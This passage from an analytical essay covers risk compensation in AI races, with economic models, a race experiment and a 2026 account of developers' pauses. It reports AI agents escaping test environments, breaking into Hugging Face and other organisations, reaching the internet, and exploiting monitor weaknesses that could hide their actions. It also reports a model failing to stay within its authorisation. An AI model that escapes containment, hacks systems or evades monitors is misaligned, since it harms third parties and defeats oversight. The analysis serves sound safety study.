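| Safety knowledge | Performance, one developer | Risk, one developer | Performance, two rivals | Risk, two rivals |
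|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50% | 60 | 60% |
| 150 | 75 | 50% | 90 | 60% |
| 200 | 100 | 50% | 100 | 50% |
| 400 | 100 | 25% | 100 | 25% |

From 100 to 150, alignment work makes systems more capable but no safer. Someone measuring the ratio by rate of progress could then find that it hardly falls, because progress on alignment also speeds up capabilities. Once performance reaches its limit, developers can't convert further safety knowledge into performance, so all of it reduces the risk.

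Trager and his colleagues call this limit the performance boundary. Oddly, it means that safety breakthroughs may do the most good when developers care little about safety, because reckless developers are already at the boundary. When developers are fairly careful, only large improvements are sure to make systems safer. This part of the model is less convincing for AI in 2026, because developers keep finding ways to make AI systems more capable. Modeling Cooperation concedes that alignment work may also push the boundary outwards, an effect the model doesn't include. If it does, some risk compensation would occur even at the boundary, though probably less than far from it.

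In the 2022 model, a breakthrough can leave the world in more danger than before, but only if it works equally well at every level of performance and a particular formula decides who wins the race. Modeling Cooperation calls both assumptions "quite restrictive" and considers the result highly unlikely in practice. The more realistic worry is losing part or all of the benefit. Competition, harm to outsiders and a lack of regulation all make such losses larger.

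### When danger makes developers slow down

If less danger encourages speed, more danger might produce restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines this with a model of two firms that can each develop at any speed from zero to one. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research or in society's preparation more generally, rises at a constant speed *g* between zero and one. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may happen at any moment and end both firms' profits.

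Each firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at the lower rate *β* with its rival's. In the simplest version, the hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes) is the same everywhere above the threshold. Suppose both firms start level with the threshold and base their decisions only on current positions. The outcome then depends on how the hazard compares with two cutoffs:

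- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms race, and permanent restraint is impossible.
- Between the cutoffs, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint can last, but a race in which both firms always go at full speed cannot.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that two firms get by racing together instead of keeping pace with safety. If the hazard is smaller than that, both firms find the race worth the danger. The upper cutoff is higher because a firm that slows down alone loses ground to its rival, so it takes a larger hazard to justify slowing down.

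Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations use *α* = 2 and *β* = 1. With those values and a hazard of 0.3, racing is the only outcome if safety advances at 50% of full speed. At 80%, racing and restraint are both possible, and at 90%, constant racing can no longer last. Faster safety progress encourages restraint because firms give up less growth by waiting for it.

In these results, greater danger makes the firms more careful, as the alarm view predicts, but a higher ratio of capabilities progress to safety progress makes them less careful. Capabilities advance at speed one in the race and safety at *g*, so the ratio is 1/*g*. When it is high, the firms would have to give up a lot of growth to show restraint. Firms that would show restraint from a smaller gap also race on if capabilities start too far above the safety threshold, because safety would take too long to catch up.

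Alignment work can therefore encourage restraint, if it raises *g*, or racing, if it makes systems less dangerous above the threshold. With *g* at 0.8, cutting the hazard from 0.5 to 0.15 moves the firms from a situation where constant racing cannot last to one where permanent restraint is impossible. If they then race for ever, a disaster is eventually certain, although each moment of the race is less dangerous than before. Restraint would have carried no danger. This is a version of the dangerous valley in which both firms understand the risk perfectly.

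Restraint also depends on what rivals can see. If a firm can hide its progress for a time *L* before deployment, it can race unnoticed and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival reacts. When the hazard is low, restraint fails even if *L* is very short. At intermediate hazards, it lasts only if *L* is short enough, and at high hazards it can last however long *L* is. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten this delay.

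But openness does not always help. According to *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, developers compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but may cut corners on safety to win when they learn that they are close. Fudenberg and Koh's argument for openness applies best to firms that are already holding back and want to check that their rival is too.

The firms in their model do no alignment work themselves, since *g* is fixed from outside. Like the laboratories in Gan's model, they know exactly how dangerous their work is.

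### How much of the gain laboratories give back

Gan estimates the size of risk compensation in the same takeoff scenario, where racing laboratories run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. He supposes that safety research becomes 25 percent more productive. If the laboratories kept half of their compute in capability research, the risk would fall to 63 percent. Instead, they raise that share to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements he tries, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain, so alignment work still reduces the risk.

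When safety research is less productive, the laboratories also race faster. At three-quarters of the original productivity, they put 95 percent of their compute into capability research, and the risk rises to 89 percent. A month of delay provides so little protection that waiting isn't worth it. This is a problem for the alarm view, because the laboratories know the danger has grown and still speed up. They slow down in response to danger only if they expect to use the extra time to reduce it.

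Gan also imposes larger safety shares directly, taking the compute from customer services, and lets the laboratories choose how much research to do. The ratio in compute follows from his results:

| Rule | Compute for safety | Compute for capability research | Ratio | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 50% | 10 | 75% |
| Higher safety share | 10% | 58.9% | 5.9 | 67.5% |
| Much higher safety share | 25% | 75% | 3 | 53.6% |
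| Common limit on research | 5% | 0.06% | 0.012 | 5.8% |

If the laboratories had kept capability research at 50 percent, a 25 percent safety share would have brought the ratio down to 2. Instead, the ratio is 3, because they take still more compute from their customers. The common limit reduces the risk far more, with no extra compute for safety, because it nearly stops capability research. That is an extreme policy, and it works only if safety knowledge keeps growing in the meantime, as Gan assumes.

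A common limit lowers the risk by 21 percentage points if the risk at full speed is 25 percent, and by 69 points if it is 75 percent. Gan also fixes each laboratory's research share for the whole period, so none can slow down after seeing something alarming. His model shows how laboratories with fixed plans respond to better safety technology, but it can't show whether a frightening event would change those plans.

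### A race between paid volunteers

There is little direct evidence on how people behave in such races. In July 2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reported on 338 participants who played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved the player 1.5 steps and earned 1.4 more points that round, whatever the rival did. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who had moved furthest won 100 points.

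Unsafe choices put the winner at risk of losing everything earned in the game. The probability of this loss was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

The researchers preregistered two predictions, and the data supported neither. Players with a maximum risk of 90 percent were not detectably more careful than players with a maximum of 60 percent, and players' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The first result matters more here because strong risk compensation would have led players to choose Unsafe more often when it was less dangerous, and there was no sign of this. If real developers behaved the same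 way, alignment work would keep its full benefit, but developers would also fail to become more cautious as danger increased.

The better-known findings come from analyses that the researchers decided on after seeing these results:

- A player whose rival had just chosen Unsafe had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of choosing Unsafe. If the player would otherwise have done so half of the time, this means about 65 percent of the time.
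- When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 26 percent in one analysis. In another, which did not account for players' first choices, the reduction was 21 percent and could easily have been chance.
- For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect of a lead pointed the other way.

The evidence that players copy a rival's risky choices is therefore better than the evidence for the claim in the paper's title. Even so, the rival's choices may not have caused the players' choices, because each choice depended on the whole game so far. Players could also risk only their own winnings, whereas the dangerous valley exists because developers put other people at risk.

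### Do cautious developers lose the lead?

An argument from April 2026 holds that safety research can increase danger by handing the lead to reckless companies. As long as safety measures are voluntary, it says, cautious companies adopt them and slow down while reckless ones carry on. The argument has four premises:

1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster.
2. Cautious companies develop more slowly because of their higher safety standards.
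3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious companies adopt more of the new safety measures than reckless ones do.

The first premise is plausible because better models attract investment and help build their successors. But rivals can copy ideas, hire each other's staff and learn from released products, so a lead may not keep growing. The argument includes the concession that the top companies have similar capabilities despite their different attitudes to safety.

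Its proponent thinks the second premise may be the weakest. Some safety measures burden a laboratory much more than others. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory that moved five percentage points of its compute from capability research to safety would finish the 18-month takeoff only a little over half a month later. Repeated failed tests, long pauses and turning down profitable contracts would set it back much more. But caution can also help a laboratory, as when Anthropic's share price rose after it announced its delay, and some alignment methods, such as RLHF, make products more useful.

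The third premise seems right for companies with equally capable systems. Whether safety research backfires depends on how much the lead changes. Suppose a cautious and a reckless company are equally likely to win, with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if the cautious one wins and 40 percent if the reckless one does. The overall risk is 30 percent. If new safety research halves the cautious company's risk to 10 percent but slows the company down, the overall risk rises only if its chance of winning falls below one-third. That could happen after a long delay, but probably not after a few extra tests.

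The fourth premise is persuasive for expensive measures but much less so for cheap ones. Even a reckless company would want a technique that stops its agents from deleting customers' files. The argument applies to research showing that developers need costly safeguards. Research that makes safeguards cheaper has the opposite effect, because it narrows the cost gap between companies that use them and companies that don't.

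It also isn't clear that reckless companies speed up when a cautious one slows down. In Gan's main scenario, if one of three laboratories almost stops capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, but this is only 27 percent of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. Gan also finds that rivals may speed up after a small slowdown if the commercial prize is less valuable.

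The practical conclusion is to spend more on policy work, without cutting research if possible. This makes sense even if the premises are only partly true, because a rule that binds reckless companies ends the uneven adoption of safeguards. But this does not mean safety research is harmful in the meantime, since regulators can only require safeguards that somebody has developed. Lowering the ratio helps most if reckless companies also adopt the results, and an industry-wide ratio does not show whether they do.

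### Whether more capable developers can afford more safety

The opposing claim is that capabilities work can itself pay for safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* explains it with a "rushed reasonable developer", who shares the safety researcher's values and beliefs but has to keep ahead of a competitor. The developer's safety budget is how much usefulness it will give up for safety. (Redwood Research is a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems that might be misaligned.)

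The claim depends on diminishing returns to capability. Going from a one-month lead to a two-month lead may matter a great deal to such a developer, while going from twelve months to thirteen matters little. A developer with a long lead therefore loses little by giving up a month for testing. If capabilities work lengthens the lead, the developer will spend more on safety.

Redwood Research expects this effect to be weaker than it first appears, because advances spread to rivals through products, hires, conversations and hacking. If a rival quickly copies an advance, the developer's lead does not grow and both companies have more dangerous systems. The claim also fails when a developer adopts safety measures mainly to satisfy regulators, staff or the public. The developer then has a reason to choose measures that these people like or can easily check, and it may spend a larger budget on measures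 that look protective but do little to reduce risk.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models the effect of subsidising compute for developers, who split it between performance and safety. A large enough subsidy to one developer can make a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because that developer then has enough compute both to win the race and to be safe. But subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes everyone less safe. "Safety-conscious" here means believing that safety takes a lot of compute. The safety-budget claim therefore holds best for a developer that is far ahead or far more careful, and gives little support to a company that considers itself slightly more responsible than its competitors.

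In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it can raise or lower the risk of disaster once AGI arrives, depending on the size of the market. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

Jensen and colleagues also show why a constant ratio does not guarantee constant safety. In their model, the odds of avoiding a disaster grow with compute spent on safety and shrink as performance rises. If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by *c*, those odds change by a factor of

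***c*^(*α* − *θβ*)**

Here *α* measures how well safety responds to compute, *β* measures how well performance does, and *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. (This *α* and *β* have nothing to do with the profit rates in Fudenberg and Koh's model.)

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and the developer starts with a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. Quadrupling both kinds of compute leaves their ratio unchanged, but it raises the chance of disaster to about 13.6 percent if *θ* is 1.5 and lowers it to about 7.3 percent if *θ* is 0.5. Jensen and colleagues note that how safety responds to compute has been studied far less than how performance does, so nobody can yet say which case is closer to reality.

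## What AI developers did after alarming results and after reassuring ones

Real developers find out how dangerous their systems are as they go along, unlike the laboratories in Gan's model. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. The companies' responses are the closest thing to direct evidence on the alarm effect, though the cases are few and most of the details come from the companies themselves.

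The table below lists six decisions to hold back. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks and its developer rewards the attempts that score well. "Critical" is the highest danger level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

| Decision in 2026 | What the company had learned | What it gave up | How long | What ended it | What else could explain it |
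|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity | RL training of models meant for release, and its largest planned RL run | Two weeks; until 28 August for the large run | Stronger isolation and monitoring | Repair of insecure systems; outside scrutiny |
| OpenAI's September pause | A research model had reached the internet | RL training and internal use of its strongest models | 11 days | Repairs, after agents tested the defences | Repair of insecure systems |
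| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorisation | A release planned for October | About seven weeks | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead | Customers would have disliked the product |
| Anthropic's summer halt | Claude had broken into three organisations | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier RL environments | Several weeks for the environments | Unclear | Fear of liability for another break-in |
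| Meta's delay of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Its launch date | Unclear | Unclear | An unfinished product |
| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | No incident, by its own account | A November start for its next model | At least six weeks | Still in force in early December | Protection of trade secrets; reputation |

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, noticed an intrusion in mid-July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible, according to KTVU. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the models had escaped from a test environment and had also broken into four services that OpenAI did not name.

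OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons for slowing down: the attack, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. The order of events suggests that the attack stopped the work and the finding about Astra made the conditions for resuming it stricter. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. On 7 August it concluded that Astra might be Critical, and it then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

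The attack was a warning shot, an event that shows a danger clearly while the damage is still limited. It revealed a capability, since weaker agents could not have carried it out. But the alarm effect requires executives to conclude that capabilities in general have advanced faster than safety, and they can respond to a break-in by fixing the flaw that allowed it without drawing that conclusion. Much of OpenAI's response was this kind of repair. It isolated risky workloads more strictly and removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

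The August pause was partial. Smaller training runs continued, and so did work on customer products. OpenAI later wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the largest planned RL run waited longest, until 28 August. Still, the company described "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its new monitoring will keep using computing power, by its estimate about 20 percent as much as the activity being monitored. Monitoring that reveals misbehaviour is alignment work. OpenAI also moved safety and alignment experiments into its new secure environments first, so other experiments had to wait. Alarm therefore lowered the ratio of capabilities work to alignment work in at least part of the company.

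These measures did not prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, tightened security and had teams of agents try to break out of the new enclosures. Some succeeded, and OpenAI repaired the weaknesses they found. It resumed RL training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, and announced the restart three weeks later, on 23 October. The 11-day figure comes from a company post quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

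The evidence for restarting was only moderately reassuring. OpenAI had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but harder routes may have existed. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches.

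This pause began because of alarm and ended because of safety work. That is how a pause should go if the work made OpenAI's systems as safe as the company believed, but it is an example of complacency if the work fell short. Outsiders have no good way to tell which happened.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, is better evidence that bad test results can stop a release. The company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). But customers also dislike an agent that exceeds its instructions and describes its work badly, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back, and its caution would be better tested by a model that users liked but that endangered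 other people.

### Similar break-ins, different responses

Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and announced on 30 July that Claude had broken into three organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post from the end of August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. Halting evaluations prevents further break-ins during tests, but it also stops work meant to find out what a model might do, so alarm reduced one kind of alignment work for a while.

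Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse AI had broken into another company, and blamed a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular, a security startup. In mid-September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He mentioned the delay while implying that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. A company can thus present its own restraint as evidence of safety, which can reassure people that no rule is necessary.

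Google's model had broken into three companies as early as May, but Google disclosed this only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it. Google released four Gemini 4 models from mid-October to 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a piece reposted on the news and commentary site Freedom Bunker. If a break-in were enough to make a developer slow down, Google should have slowed down too. However, it may have tightened its testing in ways the public can't see, and its incidents may have worried it less than the Hugging Face attack worried OpenAI.

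In Gan's main scenario, when one laboratory almost stops capability research, the other two slow down as well. Google's releases show no sign of this effect, since Google kept a fast schedule while OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back releases. But nobody knows how fast Google would have moved otherwise, and OpenAI's pauses were much shorter than the near-stop in Gan's scenario.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier" and the November delay

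Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, between OpenAI's two pauses. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate on the pace of progress and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one it could take alone. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed about pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

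Agreeing in public required little of these companies. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. The promise about evaluators was at least specific enough to check, and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that the companies have kept it only in part. They have let evaluators in but have not shown them everything an employee can see, because they have intellectual property to protect and full access turned out to be expensive and annoying. The missing access matters because outsiders can find problems even after a company has looked for them, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI.

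The second essay, on 30 November, announced costlier steps. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend its delay in pretraining beyond January if necessary. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, adds that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from the teams that make its models more capable, and was moving more than 100 others. It had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

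Amodei described a decision to demand better alignment and security before training a more powerful generation of models. If his account is right, this is the best example of alarm at a company that had not had an incident of its own. It is close to a pure alarm effect, since the company held back because of what it expected its next model to be able to do.

The staff moves may matter more than the delay. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), pointed out that the delay was only one of several costly steps. Moving researchers from capabilities to alignment shrinks one group and enlarges the other. If a hypothetical company with 1,000 capabilities researchers and 100 alignment researchers moved 100 people this way, the ratio would fall from 10 to 4.5. It would stay there after training resumed, unless they moved back.

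Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month lead. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that, in notes to the essay, he acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for some of the delay. Customers could also keep using Anthropic's existing models, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

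Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, makes the most detailed case for doubting Anthropic's account of the delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when pretraining starts, and Anthropic alone decides when its systems are ready. It had also released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the products that would earn money that quarter, on 9 November, before the announcement.

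The blog's author also found that Anthropic had disclosed the delay on 26 October in the prospectus for its share sale, where it said the reason was to protect its model weights from theft. Anthropic probably did postpone something, as the author accepts, because inventing a delay in a prospectus would have risked legal trouble. But model weights are also the company's most valuable property, and it would want to protect them even if it cared nothing for public safety.

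Publicity is another possible motive. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and Nolan notes that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates who had once been close to the company. Restraint can also help with recruitment. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies often then take an interest in the practice. The share price rose about 7 percent, according to Tech Trenches, but the rise is less informative than the headlines suggested because the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

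None of these motives rules out real alarm. A company that wanted only publicity could have announced the delay without moving more than 100 employees. The critics do show that outsiders can check little about a delay like this. The same is true of Tech Trenches' example of a longer delay. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead.

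The second essay also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a newly trained frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Safety work is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety work. The restriction therefore depends on a distinction between capabilities and alignment that is hard to draw, since an RLHF experiment could plausibly count as either. Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as Anthropic's own wait. The difference makes sense for a company worried about rivals, because it would not fall behind them during a wait that applied to everyone.

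Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied within hours. According to UA.News, they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Such limits would cap AI's abilities without restricting how fast companies reach the cap. OpenAI did not delay in response to Anthropic's delay, although it had paused twice that year for its own reasons.

### Launches and the safety evidence behind them

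Safety evidence causes a launch if the company would not have released the system at that time without it. Otherwise, the evidence only accompanies the launch. Google's response to ChatGPT is an easy case to judge. In 2022 Google offered its own chatbot, LaMDA, to only a limited number of testers, partly because it feared for its reputation. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, Google's managers declared a "code red". Nico Grant (2023) reported in *Google Calls In Help From Larry Page and Sergey Brin for A.I. Fight* that the company planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept and to speed up its product reviews. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023.

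Google accepted more risk because a rival had shown how much people wanted the product, not because a new safety result had reassured it. This supports the view that money and rivalry are the main drivers of such decisions. But alignment work may have contributed indirectly. OpenAI had used RLHF to make ChatGPT helpful and polite, and a ruder chatbot would probably have worried Google less.

Anthropic's policy revision of February 2026 also had more to do with competition than with reassurance. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The new version dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company that loosens a rule because rivals won't wait may be as worried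 as before, whereas complacency would mean loosening it out of unfounded confidence in its safeguards.

Anthropic nevertheless delayed its next model nine months later, even though American companies are rarely far ahead of one another, so its written policy was a poor guide to what it did. Pledges are still useful, because if a company publishes the conditions under which it will pause, outsiders can check whether it has kept its word. They can't do that for a delay that the company may end whenever it is satisfied. But companies can rewrite the conditions as their models approach them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework by August, in its case after an alarming incident.

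On 1 September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating, and it began releasing the model two days later. The company had suspected since 7 August that the model was at that level, so it had nearly four weeks to prepare. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get access to the model's full abilities.

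OpenAI's framework, as revised in 2025, requires sufficient safeguards before the company deploys a model with such dangerous abilities. If OpenAI meant to follow that rule, the safeguards on this model allowed it to release a system it otherwise could not have. Whether that was good or bad depends on how well the safeguards hold up. Competition also gave OpenAI a commercial motive to launch.

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in Claude Opus 5.5 as "low", slightly worse than the "very low" it gave Opus 5, and released the model anyway. This does not fit the usual account of complacency, in which better safety results encourage a release. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic still considered "low" acceptable. Readers who see only the word "low" may find it reassuring, but they would have to compare two reports to notice that the rating had worsened.

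Developers usually publish such ratings in a system card, a safety report released with the model, after they have decided to launch. System cards therefore show evidence that was good enough to launch, or that the company treated as good enough, and leave out the releases that bad evidence prevented. The GPT-6.1 Astra case is useful because the public heard about a launch that did not happen.

Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, two days before Anthropic's stock market debut. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that subscribers to several paid versions of ChatGPT could use it the same day. OpenAI had first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to subscribers over the following days. *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (InfoCity, 2026), on a Russian-language technology site, reports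 that the new model is again rated Critical in cybersecurity and "high" in biology and chemistry. It is also OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up the development of new AI.

Habituation could explain the faster rollout, because a second Critical model is less shocking than the first. Better protection could also explain it, since InfoCity reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters. The difference of a few days is too small to distinguish between these explanations. The price may matter more, because people tend to use more of something when it gets cheaper, and OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beats its predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. If use tripled, the chance of harm per use would have to fall by two-thirds to keep expected harm the same.

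A smaller decision in December shows how hard it can be to separate safety from business. In August OpenAI planned to end access to its models through Cursor, a coding tool owned by Musk's company SpaceX, because it was not confident that SpaceX would obey its terms of service. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps the models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and gives more developers and businesses access to Astra, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The agreement includes stronger protections on how people may use the models. OpenAI's original worry was partly about a rival, and neither company has published the financial terms. The protections may have changed OpenAI's mind or made a profitable deal easier to defend.

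### Spending and staff during the pauses

Data centre construction continued while developers paused some training. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion the year before. That is almost $2 billion a day, or about $22 billion during an 11-day pause. The comparison is loose, because the money also pays for ordinary cloud services and none of these companies is OpenAI or Anthropic, although Microsoft and Amazon supply computing power to them. The companies made these plans before the Hugging Face attack, so the total isn't evidence of how investors reacted to it.

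Developers might recover some of the time they give up by delaying. Suppose the computing power available to a company doubles every year. After a six-week delay it has about 8 percent more, and a training run that would have taken 90 days takes about 83, so the company gets back one of its six weeks. This is a mild form of capability overhang, which would be stronger after a longer pause. Raising money also did not become noticeably harder. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its share sale less than a month after telling investors about the delay, and OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November.

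Inside OpenAI, alarm seems to have had a more lasting effect on staff. The time its researchers recorded on safety and alignment rose 77 percent from January to September, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). This was the largest absolute increase among the company's major research areas, and it sped up after the Hugging Face incident. If time spent on capabilities had stayed the same, a capabilities-to-alignment ratio of 10 would have fallen to about 5.6. OpenAI probably increased other research too, and some of the rise came before July, so the incident can explain only part of it.

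These hours include only human work, but the researchers now also use AI agents. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, 62 percent more than in September. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but in only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models. If agents help capabilities researchers more than alignment researchers, the ratio of capabilities to alignment could be rising when measured by rate of progress while falling when measured by staff time.

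## How governments and the public responded to AI progress and safety promises

Passing a law may take years, far longer than the hours a company needs to stop a training run, so many of the rules that bound AI developers by late 2026 stem from events long before that summer's break-ins. For each government response, it helps to know whether a new capability, a misbehaving system or a company's promise prompted it, and whether it was binding.

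### From the open letters to the Paris summit

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training stronger models for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no major laboratory paused. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it did not oblige them to do anything. No AI system had yet caused a disaster, so the letter and the statement were mainly reactions to capability.

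According to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the Biden administration brokered voluntary safety commitments from leading companies in July and September 2023. These commitments did not stop Biden from issuing a binding order that October, which required developers to notify the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. But presidents can revoke executive orders, and Trump revoked this one in January 2025.

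In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration with the EU at a summit in England. The signatories agreed that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm, but the declaration did not require them to act.

The EU went furthest. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Legislators had begun to discuss such rules before ChatGPT's release, but its success made them a main issue in the 2023 negotiations. The final Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks and to report serious incidents. This is probably the best example of visible capability leading to a binding rule.

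California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, submit to outside audits and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after opposition from large technology companies (Social Europe, *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, 2026). One of his stated reasons was that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", which makes the risk of complacency an argument against regulation. This is a poor reason for having no law, because the veto left the public with the companies' own promises, which can be just as reassuring. Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, a year later, and in 2026 he told state authorities to draw up new proposals, including a possible "kill switch" for frontier models.

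By early 2025 governments were more worried about one another than about AI safety. In January the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled OpenAI's best, and Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. At the Paris AI summit in February, the European Commission announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment, and Vice President Vance said the AI future would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration. DeepSeek's progress had alarmed the American government, which responded by competing harder.

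### From the break-ins to the White House accord

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before their release. It was his administration's first safety measure of the year, and it too was apparently a response to AI capabilities, in this case what the models could do in cyberattacks.

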